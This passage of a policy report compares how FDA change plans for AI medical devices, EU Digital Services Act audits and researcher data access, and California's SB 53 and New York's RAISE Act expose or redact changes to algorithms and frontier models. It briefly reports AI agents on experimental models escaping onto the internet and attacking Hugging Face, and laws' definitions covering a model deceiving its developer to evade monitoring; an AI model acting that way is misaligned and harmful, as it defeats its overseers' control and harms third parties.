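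FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for industry, describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster if accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, finds it 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, and releases it without a new submission. The manufacturer then wants to change the dose of the imaging drug sold with the system. That change is not in the plan and could affect safety, so it needs FDA's review.

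FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the submission and can ask for revisions. If problems remain, it may authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The authorization letter cites an approved plan by title and version number.

### Fibresolve, a device changed under its plan

Fibresolve, software from the California company IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorized the software and its change plan in 2024 through the De Novo route.

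Anyone looking up such a device would normally start with FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. FDA compiles the list from public information to increase transparency, and warns that it is not exhaustive. Entries include the company, the device and a submission number, which identifies the file that the public summary belongs to. Fibresolve's number is DEN220040. In *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, Carey noted that FDA supplies "releasable information" such as these summaries but omits most of what companies submit.

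For a De Novo device, the public decision summary is meant to give an objective and balanced account of the evidence behind FDA's decision. If the device has a change plan, FDA recommends that the summary outline the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance each change must reach and how users will learn about updates. The summary can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Readers of a summary that follows this advice would know roughly what could change and what tests the changes would have to pass. But the summary covers the original decision, so it would not normally include the results of later tests.

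IMVARIA published those results itself. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which has company co-authors, describes a second version of Fibresolve made under the plan. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can forcefully breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

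The paper discloses the pass marks. The new version needed a sensitivity above 30%, meaning that it identified more than 30% of the patients with IPF, and a specificity above 80%, meaning that it correctly cleared more than 80% of the other patients. The company also tested whether either figure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version's, a margin set in the plan's protocol.

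| Measure, all 300 patients | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (217 patients without IPF) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The new version passed, correctly identifying IPF in three more patients than the old version and correctly ruling it out in three more. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, so a net gain of six means that eight results went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the improvement may not be real. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the gains modest and found no statistically significant difference.

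Both versions missed most patients with IPF, and the pass marks were low enough to allow this. Each version found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung function was still well preserved. The margin would also have allowed an update a few points worse than the original. These limits may be reasonable for software that assists a doctor rather than replaces one, but a doctor would want to know them before relying on a negative result.

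The company used the same 300 patients as in the original study, so only the software differed between the two results. But registries and trials collected these cases between 2005 and 2018, so they may not represent today's patients. FDA recommends that protocols explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

The paper does not disclose the model's full design, the training procedure or how the software prepares the scans, describing all three as proprietary. Even so, a reader learns far more from it than from a line in a version history. In its guidance, FDA does not ask manufacturers to publish such a paper, and a company whose update had barely passed would have less reason to write one.

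### Where the record of a change goes

FDA staff confirmed in the webinar that a change needs no further FDA review if the plan lists it, the manufacturer follows the prescribed methods, and the modified device meets the performance criteria. The manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own quality records, which FDA inspectors can examine. By contrast, developers that follow the EU's code for general-purpose models send the AI Office an updated report with a changelog.

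| Record | What it shows about a planned change | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary from the original authorization | That FDA permitted it, with an outline of the tests | Anyone |
| Labeling and release notes | That the manufacturer made it, and how the device now performs | Users of the device |
| Manufacturer's quality records | The full test results | The manufacturer and FDA inspectors |
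| Manufacturer's next submission for the device | A summary of changes made since the last one | FDA |

A change is most likely to become visible in the device's labeling. FDA recommends that labeling describe the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance. The agency also has legal power to require labeling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes. A new version generally needs a new device identifier, but people can't tell from the identifier what changed. A hospital that reads its release notes may be well informed, while a patient or researcher without access to them may know only what the summary said about planned changes.

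A manufacturer may decide not to make the changes it planned, so a plan doesn't show whether a device has changed. Two devices could have identical summaries even if one still runs its original model and the other runs its fourth.

FDA may not look closely at the changes later either. If the manufacturer later needs a new submission for another reason, it should summarize what it has changed under the plan. FDA uses the summary to understand the current device but does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. If another company uses the device as a predicate, the law requires a comparison with the version FDA cleared before any planned changes, which hospitals may no longer use.

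The EU has a similar gap. Providers should register substantial modifications, but the EU's definition of these excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

An approved change can also do harm slowly, for example if a retrained model works well on its test data but not on the patients at a particular hospital. FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after updates. But *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, points out that the agency's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because that is not a reportable event. Congress has ordered FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, some stakeholders want such powers, while others think the existing ones are enough.

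### How complete the public summaries are

Researchers have audited FDA's public summaries mainly by counting what they mention. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices. Three investigators wrote a codebook of items to look for, including study design, effectiveness, safety and bias. Six team members then extracted the data and settled disagreements by discussing them with the whole group. This method records whether a summary mentions sensitivity but doesn't assess whether the sensitivity was good enough.

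*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices it identified from 2024. Only 43.5% of the summaries reported the sex of the patients in the data, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. Without these facts, a doctor can't tell whether the manufacturer tested the device on people like their patient. Outsiders also have less basis for judging a change plan, because a manufacturer may promise better results for a subgroup whose original results were never in the summary.

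Reporting may have improved. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* summarizes an earlier review of 692 devices, which found race or ethnicity data for only 3.6%, detailed performance results for 46.1%, and a linked peer-reviewed publication for 1.9%. The rise from 3.6% to 15.5% is only a rough indication, because the two audits may not have counted in the same way.

Other reviews looked at the evidence behind the devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* drew on FDA's list and the attached summaries for every device through August 2024. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports a review of 903 devices up to the same month, which found that 24% had not undergone a clinical performance study. Of the studies done, only 8% were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 2% were randomized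 trials. A later census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices that had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, but it relied partly on automated searches of published research, which can miss studies.

These counts don't measure how much FDA saw. A fact missing from the summary may be in the confidential submission, or the manufacturer may never have collected the data, and outsiders can't tell which. Adding more text to the summary might not solve the problem. Lui and Wang (2026) suggest in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little help in judging fairness, though they present this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

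Change plans are still uncommon. The audit of devices from 2024 found them in 28 of 168 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. Summaries from the time of authorization can show how many manufacturers have permission to change their devices, but researchers would need later labels or company records to count the changes actually made.

### Why details stay out, and how FDA has responded

A change plan is commercially sensitive because, unlike a finished product, it shows what a company expects to change. Brown and Szewczyk advise companies to build their plans from their product roadmaps. A competitor with the full text could see the planned features and the tests FDA had accepted for them. It could copy the tests and then cite the device as a predicate for its own product.

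These are better reasons for withholding methods than for withholding results. If an update lowered a device's sensitivity by two points, a competitor would gain little from that information, but a doctor might need it. FDA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information applies to both labels and public summaries. The guidance does not specify exactly which parts of a plan the exemption covers.

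A 510(k) applicant can also file a statement instead of publishing a summary, promising to provide safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. FDA recommends that these applicants give requesters all the information about the change plan that supports transparency about the agency's decision. But people have to know to ask, and the company handles their requests.

When FDA consulted on a draft of the guidance in 2023, commenters asked for more detail on what labels and public summaries should say about a plan. FDA staff said in the webinar that the final version added recommendations on what both should contain. But the agency kept the exemption for confidential information and did not recommend publishing the full test results after each update.

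FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. According to Greenlight Guru's *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*, it includes recommendations for public summaries. A later FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority groups. FDA also plans to explore ways to tag devices on its device list that contain large language models or similar systems, and it encourages manufacturers to include information in their summaries that would help identify these devices.

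## The EU Digital Services Act: redacted audits and vetted researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services depend on algorithms that their owners change constantly, including the recommender systems that choose which posts or videos each person sees and the moderation systems that find content that breaks the rules. The Act gives outsiders two ways to examine them. An independent auditor checks each service every year, and the platform publishes the report but may remove passages first. Researchers can also ask a national regulator to order a platform to share confidential data. Platforms have published audits since 2024, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved a request for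 confidential data.

The Act's strictest rules will soon cover ChatGPT. The European Commission added the chatbot to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*. In a talk summarized in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS called this classification odd but explained that the Act has no category for very large AI services. ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If it follows the same timetable as earlier services, its first audit probably won't be public before late 2027.

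### What the auditor checks

Very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections or fundamental rights. Under Article 34, a platform must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Replacing the whole recommender system would probably require an advance assessment, but fifty small adjustments over a year might not, even if their combined effect were as large. The platform makes the first judgment about whether a change requires one.

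Article 37 requires the yearly audit. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the legal text, the platform must give auditors all relevant data, let them onto its premises and answer their questions. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, although the Act prohibits fees that depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative," and recommends remedies unless it is "positive." An auditor who could not examine something must explain why in the report, so readers should be able to see at least some gaps in the evidence.

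The auditor assesses compliance with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether the platform is safe. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the published documents do not show whether companies are keeping people safe online. A platform could complete every required assessment and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers.

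Article 42 gives the platform three months after receiving the audit report to publish it, along with the results of its risk assessment, the measures it took to reduce the risks, and an implementation report on how it responded to the auditor's recommendations. X's second audit covered August 2024 to June 2025. If X changed its recommender system in September 2024, the public might have had to wait about a year to read an auditor's view of the change, and X could have changed the system again by then.

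### What a platform may remove

A platform may remove information from the public reports if it considers that publication might:

- disclose confidential information belonging to the company or its users
- cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service
- undermine public security
- harm users

The platform must then send the complete reports to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it has its EU base. It must also state its reasons for removing the information, according to the copy of Article 42 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. An earlier version of the Commission's guidance on risk assessment reports said that the platform must "thoroughly justify each redaction."

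This is a stronger safeguard than in the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which does not require developers to explain their omissions. Under the DSA, officials can compare the public and complete versions and read the reasons for the differences. But Article 42 does not require a platform to get approval before removing a passage, or to publish its reasons. The threshold for removal is also low, because the platform only has to consider that publication "might" cause one of the listed problems.

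Members of the public can ask the Commission for the complete version. The Commission resisted one request for a platform's full risk assessment, and the requester complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, in September 2024. The Commission was investigating the company, so it relied on a presumption that documents in investigation files stay confidential. It also cited the company's commercial interests. The Ombudsman questioned whether the presumption applied, because the platform's duty to publish a non-confidential version suggested that the Commission could release at least part of the report.

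### What readers can learn from a published audit

X's *Independent Audit* (2024) contains a redaction that removes almost no useful information. The general information at the start identifies the service, the company that runs it and the company's address in Dublin. It gives the contact person's title, "Global Head Compliance," but omits the name and the part of the email address before "@x.com." Readers still know which company the auditor examined and which office is responsible for compliance, and the missing name has no bearing on whether X obeyed the law.

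Removing test results would matter much more. The 86-page audit that X (2025) published the following year describes the auditor's test procedures, including their timing and results, and summarizes the conclusions for each applicable part of the law. A reader can see which duties the auditor tested and how, but would need X's internal data to repeat the tests.

The public version of Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) is labeled "Non-Confidential Version." Readers can infer from the label that a fuller version may exist, but not how much is missing. The document also includes management's own list of the rules it believes YouTube complied with, so readers can compare the company's view with the auditor's.

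The published reports still include some unfavorable findings despite the redactions. Scott and Jahangir describe how Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that the checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Both sides' reasoning is public, so readers can follow the dispute without access to confidential data.

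Important information can be missing from a public report because the platform never measured it, rather than because it was redacted. TikTok reported in its 2026 risk assessment that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir found it unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. The labeled videos would be about 95% of the total if TikTok hosted 80 million such videos, but only 10% if it hosted 757 million. Readers can't tell from the published figure whether TikTok measured the total.

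The public has some ways to check the reports. Scott and Jahangir used a searchable library of them to compare companies and years, and found, for example, that Snapchat had added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. The library's search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that describe the same risk differently. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) discusses how researchers can also compare the EU's public database of moderation decisions with the totals in platforms' own reports.

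The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared audits across platforms and found that results were steadily improving, though content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. KPMG has a commercial interest in audits, and better results could reflect better paperwork as well as safer services. In CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024), campaigners warned that risk assessments could become a "tick box" exercise. They wanted platforms to explain how the findings had influenced the design of their services, including the algorithms.

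### Who can apply for confidential data

Article 40 lets researchers request data that a platform does not publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which supplements the Act, sets out the detailed procedure. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025).

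The regulation's examples of data that researchers may request are useful for studying changes. They include changelogs for moderation systems and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users before deciding which to release. In the refusal example, a researcher with this kind of access could ask for the results from before and after the update.

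Ireland handles most applications because most of the platforms have their EU base there. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to protect the data and must show that they need both the data and the period of access they request. Their research must contribute to understanding systemic risks or the measures against them. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

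Researchers do not have to live in the EU, but Weller noted that they must apply separately for each platform, even for a study that compares several.

To help researchers find suitable data, each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds and suggest how it could share each type. The catalogue does not have to be complete. Researchers may request data it doesn't mention, but they must then work out for themselves what the platform is likely to have.

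### From application to access

Researchers apply through an EU website, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform is based. Only the platform's regulator can make the final decision. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request," an order to provide the data by a set date under stated conditions. It also publishes an overview of the topic, the data and the conditions, so the public can see what researchers are studying even though the data stay confidential.

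The platform can then ask the regulator to amend the request, but only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions on access already reduce the risk enough. According to the European Commission, commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal, but may justify stricter conditions.

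If the platform disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree. Either side can also go to court.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator where the platform is based | 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons |
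| Ask to amend the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Regulator | 15 days |
| Propose mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Platform and regulator | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Platform and regulator | 40 working days |

The full process could take about 33 weeks, not counting any extension or court case. A platform may change its recommender system many times in that period. Historical test results and changelogs would still be useful if the platform had kept them.

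The regulator decides how the researchers will use the data. The platform might send them copies of less sensitive material, but the regulator can require a secure processing environment for more sensitive material. This is a protected computer system where researchers analyze the data without receiving a copy. The operator, either the platform or a third party, gives each researcher a personal login that opens only the approved data, and logs their access. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the project, so that a platform can't formally grant access but make the analysis impossible.

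Platforms must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, including codebooks and changelogs. They may not impose deletion rules or ban standard analysis tools if this would hinder the research, unless the regulator's request includes such limits. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, explains that the regulator can end access for a researcher who no longer meets the conditions.

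### An early application that failed

In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their Dutch research team's rejected request to study TikTok. The team wanted to find out how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. It requested public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's own tools, as well as non-public material such as users' reports of bad content and internal moderation guidelines.

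The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed five of the seven conditions. Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure, so inexperience only partly explains the rejection.

The application failed partly on a formality. The applicants worked full time at universities but had not proved it, because they submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator did not accept. The application also fell short on how the team would protect the data, why they needed it and what they would publish. The researchers accept much of the blame, and conclude that universities should treat an application as a legal procedure and prepare it with their lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had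 published much of their guidance. The Irish guidance came out in February 2026, the month of the rejection.

Most researchers have some of the support they would need. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) found that 85% of respondents had access to technical specialists at their organization and 74% to legal services. But these figures show only that the services existed, and few university lawyers had any experience with applications to a foreign regulator under a new EU law.

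### Results of the first year

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of the applications sought data from social media companies, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. In June, Matheson wrote that the Irish regulator had not yet sent a reasoned request to a platform. In September, Weller told the conference in Hamburg that regulators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants and had approved no one.

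No platform had received a reasoned request by September, so none had been able to formally object on trade-secret or security grounds. The delays so far have therefore come mainly from the vetting stage. It is too early to judge whether regulators will resist weak objections or whether the secure environments will work.

More evidence is available on Article 40(12), a separate rule under which researchers apply directly to a platform for data that are already public. Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, reports on a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. X had rejected about three quarters of the applications in it, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. Researchers submit their own results to the tracker, so it may not be representative. Still, the gap suggests that when platforms do the vetting, access depends heavily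 on the platform. Researchers who obtained access compared the data with posts they had collected independently and found that the data were often incomplete.

The Commission has enforced this rule. It accepted commitments from AliExpress to improve access and issued its first DSA fine to X, in a decision that also covered other breaches. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for refusing to share confidential data with a vetted researcher. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole Act on 4 December 2026.

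### Privacy, security and the burden on researchers

While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. This weakens the platforms' argument, but a customer who buys advertising statistics does not necessarily see what individuals watched or reported. The concern about researchers also has a well-known precedent from the 2010s, when an academic's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

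Researchers object mostly to the amount of work. Weller said the requirements included a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks and compliance with international security standards. She also described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), a joint paper, concluded that legal, technical and organizational barriers were holding back research. A small research group may never apply, though a large university with its own security staff can probably meet the requirements.

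The privacy argument is strong for individual viewing histories but much weaker for the overall results of an A/B test, which need not identify anyone. Changelogs rarely contain personal data, though a detailed one could help spammers evade a moderation system. Regulators set the conditions separately for each request, so they can take these differences into account. Demanding the strictest protection for every request would slow down the research that poses the least risk to users.

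Publication could be difficult even for a successful applicant. Researchers must make their results public, but Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data outside their team. A journal's reviewers then could not check a finding about a platform's algorithm against the data behind it. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive studies may need new forms of peer review.

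## California and New York: published reports with redactions

California and New York have nearly identical laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both, a developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. It may redact parts of the report but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law gives anyone outside the company a right to read that text. An earlier version of New York's law, signed in December 2025, let state officials read a developer's safety plan with almost no redactions, but the state replaced it three months later.

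### What a developer publishes with a new model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

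Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. These are the kind of facts a register contains, and they don't help a reader judge whether the model is safe.

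Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They can include all this in a system card, the long document that developers often release with a new model.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

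- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition would not cover an update that made an assistant respond worse to suicidal users, no matter how many people it harmed in separate incidents.

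### Who decides that a change is substantial

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." SB 53 does not define "substantially modified," but it requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company determines that a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Large developers in California therefore write the definition they apply to their own models, while EU providers apply one set by law.

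A precise definition would be useful to outsiders. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to publish a new report whenever the refusal rate on questions about weapons fell by more than two percentage points. Anyone who measured a three-point fall could argue that a report was due. The developer could face a penalty for not publishing one, because SB 53 penalizes large developers that do not comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promised a report only after "significant" changes would run much less risk, so developers' lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

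Smaller frontier developers must also publish a new report after substantially modifying a model. They do not need a framework, however, so the public may not know how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

In the refusal example, the developer rewrote the system prompt and loosened a filter but left the weights alone. It could argue that it was still deploying the same model, since SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training and gives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications. But the filter might be one of the safeguards that made the risk acceptable, in which case the published summary would no longer describe the system in use. The wording of SB 53 does not settle the question.

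Under SB 53, a company that uses a new model only internally does not have to publish a report, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Giving the model to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

### When the safety framework changes

A framework is a developer's standing plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels that trigger extra precautions, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

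The 30 days start when the developer modifies its framework. A developer could loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the following week, and publish the changed framework three weeks after that. The model's transparency report would have to summarize the steps the developer took under its framework, but readers might still have only the old version.

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a revision but not to list the changes. A developer that made six changes could write a page about the most prominent one and leave readers to find the other five by comparing the two versions, though it does not have to keep the old version online. Developers' own accounts of such revisions have left a lot out.

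### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. This test is stricter than the one in the Digital Services Act, which requires only a possible harm. A developer may not redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but it judges for itself what is necessary, and no official approves the redactions before publication.

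The published document must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, an explanation the public does not get under the Digital Services Act. However, the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." A developer that removed a passage about an unrepaired security flaw could write only that it had removed security information. Readers could not tell from that description if the passage had instead been removed because it was unflattering.

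Suppose that all 2,000 requests in the refusal example sought help with biological weapons, and that the developer accepted that its update was substantial. It could redact the 100 harmful answers to protect public safety and the filter's design as a trade secret. A short explanation such as "We removed 100 answers that contain usable instructions" would be safe to publish and would also reveal the number of failures. The developer would have much more trouble justifying a redaction of the fall from 98% to 95%, because the percentages would not help anyone build a weapon.

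But the developer could omit the percentages without redacting anything. As with published reports under the EU's code, a summary of the results is enough, so a report could state only that "safeguards remained effective." Developers have to explain only the text they redact, which gives a company that prefers not to explain itself an incentive to write a less detailed report instead of a detailed one with redactions.

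The retention rule has a similar gap. The developer must keep "the unredacted information" for five years, which means the original text of the redacted passages. This would cover the 100 answers only if the developer had put them in the report and then redacted them. Otherwise, it could delete the records of the whole test without breaking this rule.

### Who can read the unredacted text

SB 53 does not name anyone who may read the text a developer retains. Developers do not have to send it to the state, and researchers have no procedure for requesting it. Anthropic has let METR see material that it withheld from its public risk reports, but it did so by agreement, not because SB 53 required it.

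An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to get a yearly independent audit and show the unredacted report to the state's Attorney General on request. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch."

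The Attorney General is still the official most likely to see the unredacted text. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the office can subpoena documents during an investigation. The five-year rule stops a developer from destroying the redacted text before an investigation starts.

The Attorney General's best reason to demand the text would be SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what frontier developers say about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it, and what large developers say about whether they follow their frameworks. If the developer in the refusal example claimed that refusals had not changed, the figures would disprove it. A claim that "safeguards remained effective" would be harder to challenge, because SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

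The Attorney General also needs a reason to be suspicious, which an employee could provide. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, they can report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not forbid this by contract or retaliate. Someone who had read both versions of a report could therefore warn the Attorney General that a redaction had no legal basis. These protections do not cover telling a journalist, and the public cannot obtain the employee's report through a records request.

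The maximum penalty for a large developer is only $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, while the EU's fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. SB 53 has no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that break its publication or redaction rules.

### Confidential summaries of internal risks

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

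Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The legislature exempted them from California's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. The public can read how a developer approaches internal risks, since this is one of the ten subjects in its framework, but not what the developer found. The office itself receives only summaries, and SB 53 does not give it a right to request the full assessment.

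Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential too. From 2027, the office will give the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymized totals.

Some serious events may not count as critical safety incidents. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from the kinds of catastrophe described above. An attack that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion would probably not qualify under either provision. It might qualify under the part of the definition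 that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first judgment about whether it does.

### New York's law before and after its amendment

The original bill for New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act; New York State Senate, 2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor any unredacted material needed for the audit. They would also have had to publish the audit report with redactions and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

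The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit when it was introduced, but the later print that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 does not. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, wrongly lists the audit among the Act's requirements.

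The December text still let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety plan, which it called a safety and security protocol, on request. The copy they read could be redacted only where federal law required it. Developers could withhold trade secrets from the public but not from these officials. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, but the text gave officials no explicit right to read those records.

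Hochul signed the Act on the condition that the legislature would amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace the whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her signing memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity." She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the December version and copies most of California's law, including the redaction clause and the undefined phrase "substantially modified."

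The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around 19 March. Officials therefore had their right of access for about a week at most.

| | California's SB 53 | New York, signed December 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the unredacted safety plan | Nobody named | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request | Nobody named |
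| Must the developer explain redactions to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | No | Yes, as in California |
| Must it keep repeatable records of its tests? | No | Yes | No |
| Must it justify a material change to the plan? | Yes, within 30 days | No | Yes, within 30 days |
| What the ban on misleading the public and officials covers | Statements | Statements and omissions, if the developer knew | Statements |
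| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment helped the public by requiring developers to explain their redactions and justify changes to their plans, which the December version did not do. But it also removed officials' access and the ban on misleading omissions. That ban would have been the most direct legal protection against silent changes. A report that mentioned "effective safeguards" while knowingly leaving out a rise from 40 failures to 100 might have violated it. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have to show that the report's statements were themselves misleading.

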